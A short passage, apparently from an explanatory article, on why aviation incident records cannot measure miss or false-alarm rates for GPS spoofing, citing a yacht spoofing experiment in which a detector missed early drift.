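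For the same reason, the records cannot be used to calculate a miss rate, which requires the number of attacks that nobody noticed. They are better evidence of the effects of false alarms and lost signals, because delays, diversions and silenced terrain warnings are visible. However, they cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate either, because the counts of affected flights do not separate those that received a false terrain warning.

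Searching old logs for overlooked attacks might not help much either. On the yacht, Bhatti and Humphreys had the GPS and compass records and knew when the attack began, yet their detector missed the first 200 metres of drift. They could measure the error only because their own antenna had recorded the yacht's true position.
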